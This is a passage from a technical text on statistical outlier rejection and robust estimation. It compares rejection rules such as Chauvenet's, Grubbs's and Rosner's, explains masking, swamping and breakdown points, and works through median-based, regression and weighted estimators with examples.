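Thompson set the limit according to how many good observations the analyst is willing to lose per sample, on average. *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection* (Pearson and Chandra Sekar, 1936) discusses his rule for losses of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For ten observations, the limits are 2.04, 2.18 and 2.29 standard deviations, all of which reject the 4.6.

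The American statistician Frank Grubbs treated the question in 1950 as a significance test of the most extreme value. The analyst chooses the probability α of rejecting anything from a clean sample, usually 5 percent, and divides it among the n observations and the two directions. The limit is

(n − 1)/√n × √(t² / (n − 2 + t²))

where t is now the value that Student's distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/(2n). For ten observations and α of 5 percent, t is 3.83 and the limit is 2.29, so Grubbs's test rejects the 4.6. At 1 percent the limit is 2.48 and the test keeps it.

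The table gives the limits in standard deviations for samples of 10 and 60, and the decision on the 4.6.

| Rule | Limit for n = 10 | Limit for n = 60 | The 4.6, at 2.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peirce, one suspect | 1.88 | 2.66 | Reject |
| Chauvenet | 1.96 | 2.64 | Reject |
| Stone, 5 percent mistakes | 1.96 | 1.96 | Reject |
| Stone, 1 percent mistakes | 2.58 | 2.58 | Keep |
| Grubbs, 5 percent | 2.29 | 3.20 | Reject |
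| Grubbs, 1 percent | 2.48 | 3.56 | Keep |
| Three-sigma | 3.00 | 3.00 | Keep |
| Wright | 3.37 | 3.37 | Keep |

The patient's other records suggest that the 4.6 is genuine, but four of the eight versions in the table reject it. They measure only how badly a value fits a normal curve, and the value from a patient who responds unusually well to a drug can fit as badly as a clerical error.

### Rejection rates

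Anscombe compared the rules by how often they reject good observations. For a sample of size n, Peirce's and Chauvenet's rules reject roughly one in 2n. Wright's rejects about one in 1,000 whatever the sample size, and most modern rules, which use a 5 percent significance level, reject about one in 20n. In a thousand clean samples of ten, these rules would reject about 500, 10 and 50 observations respectively. Wright gave a reason for his rate, but Anscombe wrote of the modern one that "no one has explained why this should be so."

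He thought the mistake was to treat rejection rules as significance tests. A test is appropriate for someone investigating whether spurious readings occur in a field. A chemist doing routine analyses already knows they do, and wants to stop them from spoiling the results.

### Rejection as insurance

Anscombe compared a rejection rule to a householder's fire insurance. The householder asks what the policy costs, how much it pays after a fire and how likely a fire is. For a rejection rule, the cost is the accuracy lost by occasionally deleting good readings, and the benefit is the error avoided when a reading is bad. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, define the two quantities as fractions:

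- The *premium* is the fractional increase in the variance of the estimate when all the data are clean.
- The *protection* is the fractional reduction in the mean squared error when the sample contains a spurious reading.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, so it includes any bias as well as the variance.

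Suppose a chemist weighs a sample ten times on a balance whose standard deviation is known from long use to be 10 micrograms. One weighing has a variance of 100, so the mean of ten has a variance of 100/10 = 10. If one weighing is 60 micrograms too high, the mean is on average 6 micrograms too high, and its mean squared error rises to 10 + 6² = 46.

The chemist decides to delete the most extreme weighing if it lies more than a certain distance from the mean. Guttman and Smith found by simulation that for ten readings a limit of 2.68 standard deviations costs a premium of 5 percent, and a limit of 3.23 costs 1 percent. On this balance the limits are 26.8 and 32.3 micrograms. Their protection figures give the following mean squared errors:

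| Error in one weighing (micrograms) | No rule | Limit 26.8 | Limit 32.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 16.4 |
| 60 | 46.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 110.0 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

A chemist who knew which weighing was bad could delete it and average the other nine, for a mean squared error of 11.1. Both limits do almost as well when the bad weighing is off by 60 micrograms. When it is off by 20, they do slightly worse than keeping all ten weighings, because they seldom reject the bad one and sometimes delete a good one instead. The stricter limit is clearly better than the other only for errors of intermediate size, such as 40 micrograms.

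The same figures show how common bad weighings must be for the rule to help. With the limit of 26.8, the chemist loses 0.5 on each clean set of ten and gains 34.8 on each set with a 60-microgram error, so the rule reduces the average error if more than about one set in 70 contains such a bad weighing. With the limit of 32.3, one set in 350 is enough. Hampel's range for routine data starts at 1 percent bad values. At that rate, nearly one set in ten would contain a bad weighing, and either limit would be well worth having if the errors were usually as large as 60 micrograms.

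This approach also gives a reason for choosing one limit over another. Anscombe found that in large samples Wright's limit of 3.37 standard deviations has a premium of 1 percent, and a limit of 3.14 has a premium of 2 percent, almost regardless of the number of observations. He concluded that his results supported Wright against the many authors who wanted to fix the number of rejections per experiment. For ten observations with an estimated standard deviation, Anscombe's approximate formula gives Chauvenet's rule a premium of about 16 percent, which is more than the 11 percent premium for discarding one reading at random. Grubbs's 5 percent limit has a premium of about 3.6 percent.

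### When the calculation fails

These premiums assume that good readings follow a normal distribution. If the good readings have longer tails, any of these limits will delete more of them than the calculation allows for. Anscombe listed this as a question for further work. He also assumed that whatever spoils one reading doesn't affect the others. This assumption fails if someone knocks the balance out of adjustment halfway through the ten weighings, because that spoils every later reading.

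The chemist also knew the balance's standard deviation in advance. Without that knowledge, a rejection rule gives very little protection for its premium in small samples. For three readings and a premium of 2 percent, Anscombe's rule deletes an extreme reading only if it is more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme is. If two readings are 10.0 and 10.1, a higher third reading would have to exceed 18.3. A bad reading has an even chance of rejection only when its error reaches 79 standard deviations. Anscombe called the rule "utterly useless and absurd" in this case, and Guttman and Smith agreed. Anscombe suspected that such rules would remain weak until the analyst had about 30 degrees of freedom for estimating the standard deviation, and the sleep data provide nine. Guttman and Smith could not calculate the protection for samples of ten with an unknown standard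 deviation, because it required more computation than they could manage.

Experiments that estimate many quantities from few readings have a similar weakness. Anscombe gives an example with nine yields, from which the experimenter estimates the effects of three rows, three columns and three treatments. One yield is 13.9 and the others lie between 4.9 and 6.4. But after the fit, three yields have the same residual, 2.04, and deleting any one of them makes the remaining yields fit well. A rule based only on residuals cannot choose between them, but an experimenter would have reason to delete 13.9, because it looks like a slip for 3.9 and because deleting either of the other two would imply a negative yield in its place. Anscombe's calculations deliberately exclude such prior knowledge, so they understate what a well-informed analyst can do.

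A bad reading becomes harder to detect as the number of fitted quantities approaches the number of readings. Anscombe calculated that, at a premium of 2 percent, an error must be about 5 standard deviations before the rule deals with it well in a large sample with a single mean to estimate. That threshold rises to nearly 13 standard deviations when there are four fitted quantities for every five readings.

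Guttman and Smith also assume in their figures that a sample contains at most one spurious reading. That is reasonable if mistakes are rare. At an error rate of 1 percent, fewer than 1 in 200 samples of ten readings contain two or more spurious ones. At 10 percent, the top of Hampel's usual range, about one in four do, and two bad readings can inflate the standard deviation enough that neither is rejected.

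## Detecting several outliers at once

When two bad readings hide each other in this way, statisticians call it *masking*. Outliers escape detection because other outliers have distorted the estimates used to identify them. Such distortion can also make good observations look like outliers, which is called *swamping*.

One change to the sleep data can produce masking. Suppose the second patient's difference had been 4.5 hours instead of 2.4. The mean rises from 1.58 to 1.79 hours and the standard deviation from 1.23 to 1.53. The 4.6 is now 1.84 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.46 before, and the 4.5 is 1.77 away. Both values fall within Grubbs's 5 percent limit of 2.29, which the 4.6 exceeded when it was the only large value. They also fall within Chauvenet's limit of 1.96 and Peirce's limit of 1.88 for one suspect. Both exceed Peirce's limit for two suspects, 1.57, but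 an analyst who starts with one suspect rejects nothing and stops before applying it.

### How far out a value can be

A short calculation shows why a single value's distance from the mean can never exceed the limit of (n − 1)/√n standard deviations. Residuals from the mean always add up to zero, so if the suspect's residual is d, the other n − 1 residuals add up to −d. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at −d/(n − 1) each, and it then comes to d²/(n − 1). The total sum of squares is therefore at least

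d² + d²/(n − 1) = d² × n/(n − 1)

Dividing by n − 1 gives the smallest possible variance, d² × n/(n − 1)². Dividing d by the square root of this variance gives the limit.

The same argument works for k outliers with the same residual d. The others must now add up to −kd, and none of the k can be further from the mean than

√((n − 1)(n − k) / (kn))

standard deviations. For two equal outliers among ten this is 1.90, compared with 2.85 for a single outlier. Both could be a million hours and Grubbs's test would still keep them.

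A larger sample helps less than one might expect, partly because Grubbs's limit rises with the sample size. The table shows how many equal outliers are enough to prevent Grubbs's test from rejecting anything, however far they are from the rest of the data.

| Sample size | Grubbs's 5 percent limit | Equal outliers that escape | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.29 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 2.71 | 3 | 15% |
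| 100 | 3.38 | 8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 58 | 5.8% |

For samples of 100 and 1,000, these shares fall within the 1 to 10 percent of gross errors that Hampel considers typical of routine data. Equal outliers are the worst case. Independent errors usually scatter more widely, but a clerk who records a batch of lengths in the wrong unit produces a tight cluster, and someone who plants many similar examples in a training set can do the same.

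Pearson and Chandra Sekar worked out the consequences for Thompson's rule in 1936. Their standard deviation divides by n instead of n − 1, which makes every distance slightly larger, so the greatest possible distance for a single value becomes √(n − 1), or 3 for ten values. The second most distant value cannot exceed √(n/2), or 2.236 for ten values. When Thompson's rule is set to reject one good observation in every ten samples (his 0.10 level), the limit for ten values is 2.295, so the rule can never reject a second value. With 11 observations, the second value can reach 2.345 and the limit is 2.343, so a second rejection is possible, but only if the two outliers lie on opposite sides and the other nine values are identical or nearly so. Rejecting a third value requires at least 22 observations, and rejecting a fourth requires 32. Rejecting two outliers on the same side, like 4.5 and 4.6,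 requires at least 15.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar also drew up five small samples with obvious outliers. Thompson's rule found an outlier only in the one with a single stray value. They considered designing a test for two outliers on the same side, but it would be useless if the outliers lay on opposite sides, and they compared the statistician to a carpenter who must go to an unknown job with only one tool.

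### Removing values one at a time

The obvious remedy is to reject the most distant value, recalculate the mean and standard deviation, and repeat until the rule rejects nothing more. This works when one outlier is much further away than the next. The Analytical Methods Committee (1989), in *Robust Statistics: How Not to Reject Outliers*, gives an example with 24 measurements of copper in flour, most of them between 2 and 4 parts per million. Two are higher, at 5.28 and 28.95. With all 24 values, the standard deviation is 5.3 and the 5.28 is only 0.2 standard deviations from the mean. After Grubbs's test rejects the 28.95, the standard deviation falls to 0.69 and the 5.28 is 3.0 standard deviations from the mean, so the test rejects it too. The next most distant value is well within the limit.

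In the altered sleep data, however, the procedure stops at the first step because the value 4.6 passes the test. Pearson and Chandra Sekar warned that the process "may never get started at all" even when the outliers are obvious.

The American statistician Bernard Rosner published a better version in 1983, the generalised extreme studentised deviate test. The analyst first fixes the largest number of outliers to look for, and then removes the most distant remaining value that many times, whether or not its distance exceeds the limit for that step. Each limit is, for practical purposes, Grubbs's limit for the number of values still present. The analyst then finds the last step at which the distance exceeded the limit, and rejects every value removed up to and including that step.

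With a maximum of three, the altered sleep data give:

| Step | Values present | Most distant value | Distance (standard deviations) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 1.84 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.44 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0 | 2.07 | 2.13 |

The second distance exceeds its limit and the third does not, so the test rejects both 4.6 and 4.5, even though 4.6 passed at the first step. Rosner's limits are reliable for samples of about 25 or more, so ten values can only illustrate the method. The analyst also has to set the maximum number of outliers high enough. If the maximum is two and there are three outliers close together, the third can still mask the others.

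### Measuring from the median

Another remedy is to use measures that a few outliers can't distort much. The median replaces the mean, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) replaces the standard deviation. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median.

The altered sleep data have a median of 1.3 hours. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 1.3, 3.2 and 3.3, so the MAD is 0.4 hours, halfway between the middle two. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so dividing the MAD by 0.6745 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation and gives a unit of 0.593 hours. The 4.6 is 5.6 of these units from the median and the 4.5 is 5.4, both far beyond the common limit of 3.5. The 4.6 is also 5.6 units from the median in the original data, because changing 2.4 to 4.5 alters neither the median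 nor the MAD.

Peter Rousseeuw's course notes *Robust Statistics* (2019) give an example with the logarithms of ten incomes. Nine people earn around 20,000 dollars and the tenth earns about 4 million. The tenth value is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the three-sigma rule keeps it. But it is 31 units from the median when the unit is based on the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). Rousseeuw adds that all ten incomes might still come from a single distribution with a long tail, and that it would take a much larger sample to tell whether they do.

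The table below shows which values each of the three procedures rejects when there are more outliers. The second row changes two more patients' differences from 1.8 and 1.4 hours to 4.4 and 4.3. The third row adds ten hours to all four large values.

| Large values | One at a time (Grubbs, 5 percent) | Rosner, maximum five | Median and MAD, limit 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5, 4.6 | None | Both | Both |
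| 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 | None | All four, and the 0.0 | None |
| 14.3, 14.4, 14.5, 14.6 | None | All four | All four |

The second row shows swamping. The four large values raise the mean to 2.34 hours, which makes the unaltered 0.0 the most distant value in the sample. Rosner's procedure removes it first, and because the fifth distance exceeds its limit, the procedure labels all five removed values as outliers, including the 0.0. The median rule fails in this row because the four large values increase the MAD from 0.4 to 0.9 hours, so the 4.6 is only 2.5 units from the median. But moving the large values further away does not increase the MAD again, so in the third row all four are almost ten units from the median.

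### Breakdown points of rejection rules

In 1985 Hampel treated rejection followed by averaging as a single method and studied its breakdown point, the share of distant outliers it can tolerate before the result becomes useless. In his later summary, he reports that some published rules cannot reject even one distant outlier among 20 observations, and that Grubbs's rule can barely detect one among 10. The MAD still works when almost half the data are bad, and Hampel recommends it as a basis for reliable rejection.

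Rejection rules with a high breakdown point can still be less accurate than other robust methods. Hampel found that even good rejection rules typically lose at least 10 to 20 percent in efficiency on high-quality data compared with better robust methods, which is like throwing away 10 to 20 of every 100 observations. In a small simulation study, five statisticians who rejected values subjectively also had an avoidable efficiency loss of 10 to 20 percent.

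Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, compared the ways of finding outliers by their worst-case behaviour. They showed that robust rules and outward testing both reach the highest possible breakdown point. Outward testing starts from the inner values and works towards the extremes, as Rosner's final step does. But a breakdown point concerns only outliers arbitrarily far away, so two rules with the same breakdown point can differ greatly in how large an outlier they may miss. A closer analysis favoured the robust rules, and they gave a specific one based on a suggestion of Hampel's.

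Schultze and Pawlitschko, in *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, provide evidence that what each value is compared with matters more than the order of testing. They studied exponentially distributed lifetimes, in which short lifetimes are common and long ones increasingly rare. Their procedure removes the longest lifetime, tests the next one, and so on. If it compares each lifetime with the mean, k equally long lifetimes among n can never exceed n/k times the mean. At the 5 percent level, the limit for 20 lifetimes is about 5.4 times the mean, so four equal outliers go undetected however long they are. With the median in place of the mean, the same procedure withstands outliers in nearly half the sample.

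On clean normal data, the MAD requires about 2.7 times as many observations as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally precisely. In a small sample, the MAD can easily come out too low, and a fixed limit then rejects good values.

Tied values are a more serious problem. Suppose a coarse instrument gives six readings of 20, two of 19, one of 21 and one of 27. More than half the readings equal the median, so the MAD is zero and every other reading is infinitely many MADs from the median. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, propose a modified MAD that widens the interval around the median until it contains more than half the data. How much more depends on the size of the largest group of ties. The six tied readings make up 60 percent of the data, so the interval has to contain at least (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80 percent. The interval from 19 to 21 contains 90 percent,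 so the modified MAD is 1. The readings of 19 and 21 are then one MAD from the median, and the 27 is seven.

### Outliers that pull a line towards themselves

In a least-squares line fit, even a single outlier can escape detection, because a point far out along the horizontal axis pulls the line towards itself. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, call such a point a leverage point, which is good if it follows the pattern of the majority and bad if it does not. They note that many people find it hard to believe that the most harmful outliers may fit the estimated model well.

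The star cluster CYG OB1 is a standard example. Astronomers have recorded the logarithms of surface temperature and light intensity for 47 of its stars. According to R Documentation's *Hertzsprung-Russell Diagram Data of Star Cluster CYG OB1*, 43 of them lie on the main sequence, a steep band in which hotter stars are brighter. The other four are giants, which are cool but very bright.

SAS's *Example 12.1 Robust Regression and Leverage Points* reports a least-squares slope of −0.41 for all 47 stars. With that slope, a star twice as hot as another would give only three quarters as much light. Without the four giants, the slope is +2.05, and the hotter star would give about four times as much light.

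The residuals do not reveal the giants, which lie only 0.7 to 1.7 standard deviations from the line they have tilted. The largest residual, at 1.96 standard deviations, belongs to star 17, which is on the main sequence. Deleting that star and refitting the line would make the fit to the main sequence worse, with a slope of −0.44. The largest residual would then belong to another main-sequence star, and deleting that one as well would worsen the fit again, with a slope of −0.53.

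Deleting one giant at a time and checking the effect would not solve the problem either. Removing the brightest giant changes the slope only to −0.17, because the other three still pull the slope down. Removing those three in order of brightness gives slopes of 0.16, 0.70 and finally 2.05, so the last deletion has the largest effect.

Even a check of the temperatures alone can miss the giants. According to the figures in SAS's *Robust Regression Examples* (1999), they are 2.8 to 2.9 standard deviations below the mean temperature, just inside a three-sigma limit. On a scale based on the MAD, they are 5.7 to 5.8 units below the median.

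Robust regression fits the majority first and then identifies outliers. One method, least median of squares, finds the line with the smallest median squared residual, so nearly half the stars can lie anywhere without affecting the line much. For CYG OB1 it gives a slope of 3.97. SAS then rejects the stars far from this line and applies ordinary least squares to the rest, which gives a slope of 3.05.

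This procedure identifies all four giants but also rejects stars 7 and 9, which R Documentation counts as part of the main sequence. Rejecting these two raises the slope from 2.05 to 3.05. The data therefore support an upward slope much more strongly than they support any particular value for it. An astronomer would want to know more about stars 7 and 9 before leaving them out.

The giants are correct observations of real stars. Someone studying the main sequence has good reason to exclude them from the fit and report them separately, whereas someone describing the whole cluster should not fit a single line. This kind of masking also occurs in large samples. Hubert and colleagues describe a sky survey of 56,744 stars in which a least-squares fit made most of the data appear to follow one linear trend. A robust fit revealed a large group of bad leverage points, which were again giants.

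### Robust distances and false alarms

With several measurements per object, an observation can be unusual even if none of its values is. The usual yardstick is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. For an observation y, its square is

d² = (y − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − m)

where m is the vector of means and S is the covariance matrix, a table of the variances and of how strongly each pair of variables moves together. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. Someone 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.5. Someone equally far above average in height but below it in weight has a distance of 6.7.

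Outliers distort m and S just as they distort a mean and a standard deviation, so in 1990 Rousseeuw and Bert van Zomeren proposed calculating m and S from the core of the data. To find the core, they used the smallest ellipsoid containing about half the observations. A later version, the minimum covariance determinant, uses a subset of a chosen size, at least about half the data, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is roughly the most compact subset of that size. Distances measured from the core are called *robust distances*.

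Hubert and colleagues describe a case in which the electronics company Philips took nine measurements on each of 677 metal television parts from a new production line. The ordinary distances showed only a few isolated outliers. The robust distances showed that a long run of parts, between numbers 491 and 565, deviated strongly from the rest, and that something had also changed after the first 100. The company's engineers investigated and found explanations for both.

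The usual cutoff for such distances is set so that 2.5 percent of good observations should exceed it. For 677 parts, that means about 17 false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Critics suspected that the real number could be much higher. Hawkins and Cook (1990) responded to Rousseeuw and van Zomeren in *Outliers Everywhere*, objecting that the method may find outliers in almost any data.

Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, tested this objection on simulated normal data with no outliers. They set the cutoffs so that only 1 percent of samples should contain a false alarm. The table shows how often each distance actually produced a false alarm.

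| Method | 100 observations, 5 variables | 100 observations, 10 variables | 1,000 observations, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distances, exact cutoff | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 62.4% | 88.6% | 4.7% |
| The same, with Hardin and Rocke's cutoff | 2.4% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Forward search | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

The objection was therefore right for moderate samples. The basic robust method uses a cutoff derived for very large samples, which is far too low with 100 observations. Hardin and Rocke's cutoff, which adjusts for sample size, removes most of the false alarms. Ordinary distances would remove them too, but are vulnerable to masking. When Riani and colleagues shifted 30 percent of the observations, the ordinary distances failed to identify the outliers.

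Their own method, the *forward search*, starts with a small central group and adds the closest remaining observations step by step, recalculating the distances each time. A sudden jump in the distance to the nearest observation outside the group suggests that only outliers are left. They tried it on 100 forged Swiss banknotes with six measurements each. The distance jumped when the group reached about 85 notes, then fell as the remaining notes entered and distorted the estimates used to calculate it. An analyst who looked only at the final distances could have missed the cluster of outliers. Riani and colleagues concluded that 15 notes were outliers, perhaps the work of a second forger.

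In their simulations, the forward search also found more of the planted outliers than any competing method. The simulations used normal data and shifted every outlier by the same amount in every variable, so they provide little evidence about skewed data or outliers scattered in many directions.

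## Reducing an outlier's weight instead of deleting it

Rejection rules sort observations into good and bad. In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey showed that much of the harm can come from observations that no such rule could pick out. Tukey considered errors that mostly follow one normal curve, while a small share ε of them follow a curve three times as wide:

F(x) = (1 − ε) Φ(x) + ε Φ(x/3)

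Here F(x) is the probability of an error of at most x, and Φ is the same probability for the standard normal curve. The wide component might come from a tired observer or a worse instrument. About two-thirds of its errors lie within three standard deviations of the narrow curve, where they look like ordinary errors.

Statisticians express the damage as a loss of *efficiency*. An estimator's efficiency is the variance of the best possible estimator divided by its own variance, usually calculated for large samples. An estimator with 70 percent efficiency needs 100 observations to do what the best one does with 70. According to Hampel's 1973 survey, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70 percent when ε is 0.1. At that ε, the median is just as accurate as the mean, although it needs 57 percent more observations than the mean on clean normal data. Averaging only after removing the lowest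 6 percent and highest 6 percent of values keeps efficiency above about 95 percent for any ε from 0 to 0.1.

Outliers harm estimates of spread more. The mean deviation is the average distance from the mean. Ronald Fisher had shown in 1920 that for exactly normal errors it is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation, and most statisticians thought this settled which to use. In Tukey's mixture, an ε of 0.0018 is enough to make the mean deviation more efficient. The precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth powers of the errors, which are on average 81 times as large in the wide component. Fewer than two such observations in a thousand therefore raise the average fourth power by 14 percent.

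Nobody could detect so little contamination by looking at the data. In *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, Huber (2002) considers Tukey's most decisive contribution to the subject to be showing that practical concern had to move to "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality", because anyone would notice gross non-normality.

Careful measurements, like Tukey's artificial mixture, have longer tails than the normal curve. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys analysed nine long series of measurements and found that Student's distribution with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom described the errors well. For such errors, Hampel calculates an efficiency of 80 to 93 percent for the mean and 40 to 83 percent for the standard deviation.

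### Influence and breakdown

In 1968 Hampel introduced a way to describe how an estimator responds to a single observation. If T(F) is the value the estimator gives for a distribution F, and δₓ is a distribution with all its probability at the point x, the *influence function* is

IF(x) = limit, as ε approaches 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

An estimator's influence function at x is roughly the change in the estimate when one observation at x joins a large sample, multiplied by the sample size. For the mean, it equals x minus the mean, so it is unbounded. A robust estimator has a bounded influence function.

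The influence function describes the effect of a very small amount of contamination. For large amounts, statisticians use the breakdown point, which applies to any estimator as well as rejection rules. The breakdown point is zero for the mean and the standard deviation, because one bad value can move either any distance. It is 25 percent for the interquartile range and 50 percent for the median and the MAD.

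### Trimming and Winsorizing

The simplest robust alternative to the mean is the *trimmed mean*, which is the average of the observations left after dropping a fixed share α at each end. Trimming 10 percent from each end of the sleep data removes the 0.0 and the 4.6 and gives 1.40 hours. Trimming 20 percent also removes the 0.8 and the 2.4 and gives 1.33. Unlike a rejection rule, trimming always removes the same number of values, whether or not any look suspicious. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is α. According to *Robust estimators*, trimming 10 percent from each end of clean normal data increases the variance of the estimate by about 6 percent.

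Tukey thought reducing the influence of extreme values would be better than dropping them. The *Winsorized mean*, which he named after Charles Winsor, replaces each extreme value with the nearest value that trimming would keep. In the sleep data, 0.0 becomes 0.8 and 4.6 becomes 2.4, giving a mean of 1.44.

Huber recounts that, a few years later, trimming turned out to do what Winsorizing was supposed to do. A dropped value still affects the trimmed mean, because it decides which other values stay in. If the ninth patient's difference had been 1.3 instead of 4.6, trimming would have removed the 2.4, and the result would have been 1.26. With the 4.6 in the data, trimming removes that value and keeps the 2.4, which raises the trimmed mean to 1.40. A value of 46 would have the same effect. Winsorizing counts the 2.4 twice, so any error in that value also counts twice.

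Winsorizing still has a use in working out how accurate the trimmed mean is. The standard error is

s_W / ((1 − 2α)√n)

where s_W is the standard deviation of the Winsorized sample. For 10 percent trimming this is 0.585 / (0.8 × 3.162) = 0.231 hours, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 1.95 hours. An analyst who deleted the same two values and treated the remaining eight as a complete sample would get 0.98 to 1.82, which is about a quarter narrower. The eight values have less spread precisely because someone removed the extremes, and the ordinary formula makes no allowance for that.

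### Huber's estimator

Least squares gives large residuals so much influence because it squares them. In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed squaring only the small ones. Huber's estimator is the value that minimizes the sum of ρ(r) over all residuals r, where

- ρ(r) = r² if r is at most k in size,
- ρ(r) = 2k|r| − k² if r is larger.

The result is a weighted mean. An observation within k of the estimate has a weight of 1, and one further away has a weight of k/|r|, where r is its residual. An observation 2k away has a weight of one half, and one 10k away has a weight of one tenth. The weight multiplied by the size of the residual never exceeds k, which limits how far any single observation can pull the estimate.

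Huber derived the estimator from a model in which each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and can otherwise take any value. If the errors are symmetric, no other estimator has a smaller worst-case variance under this model. The best k depends on ε. The Analytical Methods Committee suggests 2.0 standard deviations if about 1 percent of the values are outliers and 1.4 if about 5 percent are. Many analysts use 1.5.

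For the sleep data, the MAD of 0.4 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.593, so k is 1.5 × 0.593 = 0.89 hours. The weights depend on the estimate, so the analyst has to start somewhere and repeat the calculation. Starting from the median:

1. Three values are more than 0.89 hours from 1.3. The 0.0 gets a weight of 0.89/1.3 = 0.68, the 2.4 gets 0.81 and the 4.6 gets 0.27. The other seven have full weight and add up to 8.8. The weighted mean is (8.8 + 0.81 × 2.4 + 0.27 × 4.6) / (7 + 0.68 + 0.81 + 0.27) = 1.37.
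2. Measured from 1.37, the three weights become 0.65, 0.86 and 0.28, and the weighted mean is 12.13 / 8.79 = 1.38.

Further rounds change only the third decimal, and the estimate settles at 1.384 hours. This is between the mean without the 4.6, which was 1.24, and the mean with it, which was 1.58. Moving the 4.6 and the 2.4 down to 2.27 and the 0.0 up to 0.49, then taking an ordinary mean, gives the same figure. If a slipped decimal point had turned the 4.6 into 46, the estimate would still be 1.384.

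This also removes the need to decide where the outliers begin. In the measurements of copper in flour, Grubbs's test rejected both 28.95 and 5.28. The Analytical Methods Committee points out that if the 5.28 had been 4.77, the test would have kept it, and the estimated variance would have been 0.387 instead of 0.281. The committee's version of Huber's estimator gives 3.21 parts per million in both cases, because the exact size of any value above 4.22 doesn't affect the result.

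### Letting the weight fall to zero

Under Huber's scheme, a recorded gain of 46 hours of sleep in one night would pull the estimate up as hard as the 4.6 does, although it is impossible. Hampel proposed letting the pull of an observation first level off and then fall back to zero. Statisticians call such estimators *redescending*. Hampel's has three limits, a, b and d, and for an observation at a distance r from the estimate the weight is

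- 1, if r is at most a,
- a/r, if r is between a and b,
- (a/r) × (d − r)/(d − b), if r is between b and d,
- 0, if r is greater than d.

In version 25A, the limits are 2.5, 4.5 and 9.5 MADs, or 1.0, 1.8 and 3.8 hours for the sleep data. The 4.6-hour value lies in the third zone and gets a final weight of 0.07. The estimate is 1.29 hours. Any value above about 5.1 hours would get no weight.

Tukey's *biweight* gives an observation at distance r from the estimated center a weight of (1 − (r/k)²)² up to the distance k and zero beyond it. The cutoff k is commonly set at 4.685 standard deviations. For the sleep data k is 2.78 hours, and the 4.6-hour observation is farther than that from the center, so it gets no weight. Bernoulli's semicircle of 1769 worked in much the same way.

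The table gives the weight of the three most distant sleep values under each method.

| Method | Weight of 0.0 | Weight of 2.4 | Weight of 4.6 | Estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 10 percent trimmed mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Huber, 1.5 standard deviations | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 1.38 |
| Hampel's 25A | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 1.29 |
| Tukey's biweight | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.25 |
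| Deleting the 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.24 |

The differences among the last five rows are small compared with the uncertainty in estimates from ten observations. Hampel thought that for most purposes one should round all such estimates to 1.3, or possibly 1.2 or 1.4, and that only the mean, 1.6, was clearly different.

Unlike Huber's estimator, redescending estimators can settle on different answers depending on where the calculation starts. If the ninth value were 46 and the analyst started from there, every other patient would get a weight of zero and the estimate would stay at 46. Starting from the median avoids this in a simple sample, but a reliable starting point is harder to find when there are many quantities to estimate.

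Over some range of values, raising an observation also lowers the estimate, because the observation loses weight faster than it gains distance. The effect is stronger where the curve falls more steeply. Huber criticizes the biweight for falling too steeply there and suspects that it became more popular than Hampel's estimators only because its formula looks simpler and smoother. Huber concedes that the flaw might be negligible for someone who merely uses the method.

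### Comparison with deletion

Bernoulli's objection to hard limits applies to the sleep data too. Suppose the ninth patient's difference had been 3.9 hours. Grubbs's 5 percent test would keep it, and the mean would be 1.51. At 4.0 hours the test would reject it, and the mean would drop to 1.24. A six-minute increase in one patient's sleep would lower the estimate by sixteen minutes. The 25A estimate would fall from 1.35 to 1.34, and Huber's would not change.

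How much accuracy is lost by deleting outliers instead of reducing their weight depends on the data. In 1970 and 1971, a group at Princeton that included Tukey, Huber and Hampel compared about 70 estimators on simulated samples, most of them with 20 observations. The study left out rejection rules, but a follow-up in 1972 included several. Hampel reports that when the bad values were far from the rest and clearly separated from them, rejecting them and averaging the others worked about as well as the best redescending estimators. The rules did considerably worse when the distribution had somewhat more observations at moderate distances from the center than a normal distribution would, because good and bad values overlap there. Performance also varied widely between rules.

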